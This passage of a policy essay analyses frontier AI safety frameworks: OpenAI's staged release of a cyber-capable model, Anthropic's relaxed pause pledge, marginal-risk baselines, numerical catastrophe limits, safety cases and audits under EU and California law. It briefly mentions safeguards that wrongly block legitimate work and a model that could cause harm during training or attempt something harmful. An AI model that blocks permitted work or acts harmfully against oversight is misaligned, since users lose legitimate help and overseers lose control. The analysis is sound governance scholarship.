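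OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Restricting access is a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, but it limits the danger only while the restrictions hold and nobody steals the model.

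In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of its two chemical and biological thresholds but not the second, which concerns novel weapons. The negative finding was harder to support. A demonstration can establish that a model has reached a threshold, but when testers don't find an ability, they may simply not have tried hard enough to bring it out. Anthropic could therefore have answered "not reached" or "cannot rule out" on nearly the same test results, and the two answers could lead to very different safeguards. A developer should state in advance how much evidence it needs to conclude "not reached".

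### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new policy, Anthropic relies on reports on its models' risks and on published plans for its safety work.

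The reason for the change was competition. If one careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the world may be no safer. The careful company would also lose money and influence.

The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 policy set no standard for ASL-4 safeguards against misuse, so nobody could have judged whether they were adequate. The policy also let Anthropic consider lowering its own safeguards if another developer built an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

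Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest. A company that stops only when it is well ahead will keep going in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If its competitors reason the same way, none of them will stop. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a company can pause some of its training on its own, at what it called great cost. But a partial pause of two weeks is weak evidence that a company could stop for a year.

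The new policy is easier to check in that anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a report. However, requiring the company to describe a risk doesn't limit the risk. Outsiders also can't tell when the company would pause unless it explains how it measures a "significant lead". The standard for pausing therefore became weaker without becoming much easier to check.

A better replacement would combine a goal with an enforceable limit, as American drinking water law does. Anthropic could keep adequate safeguards as its stated goal and add a rule that applies whatever competitors do. For example, it could refuse general release of a model above its second biological threshold until outside experts had made 300 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and all had failed. That would rule out a success rate above 1% for attempts of that kind. Everyone would know whether the model had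 passed, although passing would not show that it was safe.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

The limit in the example of the 200 criminal groups applied to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, because a developer isn't responsible for crime that would happen anyway. They want developers to express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

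Whether a model passes a limit on added risk depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, today's models, or competitors' models alone. Suppose the limit allows each new model to add up to one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. If the baseline is the risk just before each release, five models in a row can pass while the total rises from 2% to 7%. If the baseline stays at 2%, the total cannot exceed 3%.

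A second problem arises when two models offer the same help. Suppose either would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 3%, and having both raises it no further because attackers need only one. Each company can then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though the two companies are together responsible for the added percentage point. A regulator could solve this by comparing the risk with both models to the risk with neither, but a company can't make its competitor withdraw.

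OpenAI uses both fixed and moving baselines. Its biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, so newer AI models don't make the test easier to pass. But the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

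The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful company, but allows it to lower them to just above that level. If a competitor's safeguards stop 50% of attackers, OpenAI could drop from stopping 95% to 60% and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. An outside body would be better placed to judge, since a competitor's carelessness can also be a reason for stronger safeguards elsewhere.

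### Numerical limits on catastrophe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, are among those who call for numerical limits on the risk of an AI catastrophe. A law that allowed a developer at most a 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing everyone would still permit up to 80 expected deaths a year among people alive today, so such a limit isn't extreme.

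No test could show that a developer met the threshold. The failure-free rule would require 300 million years without a catastrophe, and the developer could fail only once. The developer would have to rely on a calculated estimate, which would have all the weaknesses of the cyber example and no past cases to check it against.

Regulators may be able to tell that a system exceeds a risk limit even when nobody could prove that a system meets it. Suppose the limit were 1 in 100 million a year and informed estimates of the risk ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Even the most optimistic estimate would exceed the limit by a factor of 10,000, so a regulator wouldn't need to know which estimate was right. The limit would then work as a ban until someone found a much better argument for safety, which is the aim of the proposals for guaranteed safe AI described earlier.

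For smaller catastrophes, a numerical limit could inform outsiders as well as restrict companies. If a company had to publish both the probability it considered acceptable and its own estimate, outsiders could see how far apart the two were and compare companies. But officials might treat a guess as a measurement, so Koessler and colleagues would use the figure to trigger further tests or a report to the regulator, not as the sole basis for a decision.

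### Safety cases and audits

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. This would put the decision earlier than a rule about release, which matters because a model with access to tools can cause harm during training. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments typical of safety cases. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

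After OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it could no longer make the first argument about cyberattacks. The other two arguments depend on how well the safeguards work and how the model behaves, and the published evidence on both is thinner. A safety case would bring the evidence together before the training run instead of after it, though that difficulty would remain. Its value would also depend on who could reject it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

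Existing law concentrates on evaluation and disclosure. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to Stelling and colleagues, providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that commits them to sending the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation.

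Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under the California law. It described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The fines may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Whether the duty to halt at Critical is legally enforceable could depend on which document contains it.

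An audit differs from disclosure in that an outsider checks the company's claims against its records. An auditor could find out how many attempts the testers made, which safeguards were active and whether managers overruled their advisers. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies of seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit, and that none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI brings in outside testers if they are available and it thinks a release warrants them.

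Even a good auditor needs a standard to check against. If a policy requires only that the company "sufficiently minimize" a risk, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedure but not that it achieved any particular level of safety. Regulators could start by making each developer state the probability of severe harm it accepts, its estimate of that probability for each model, and the baseline it used. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level themselves, as a public authority would under Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate.
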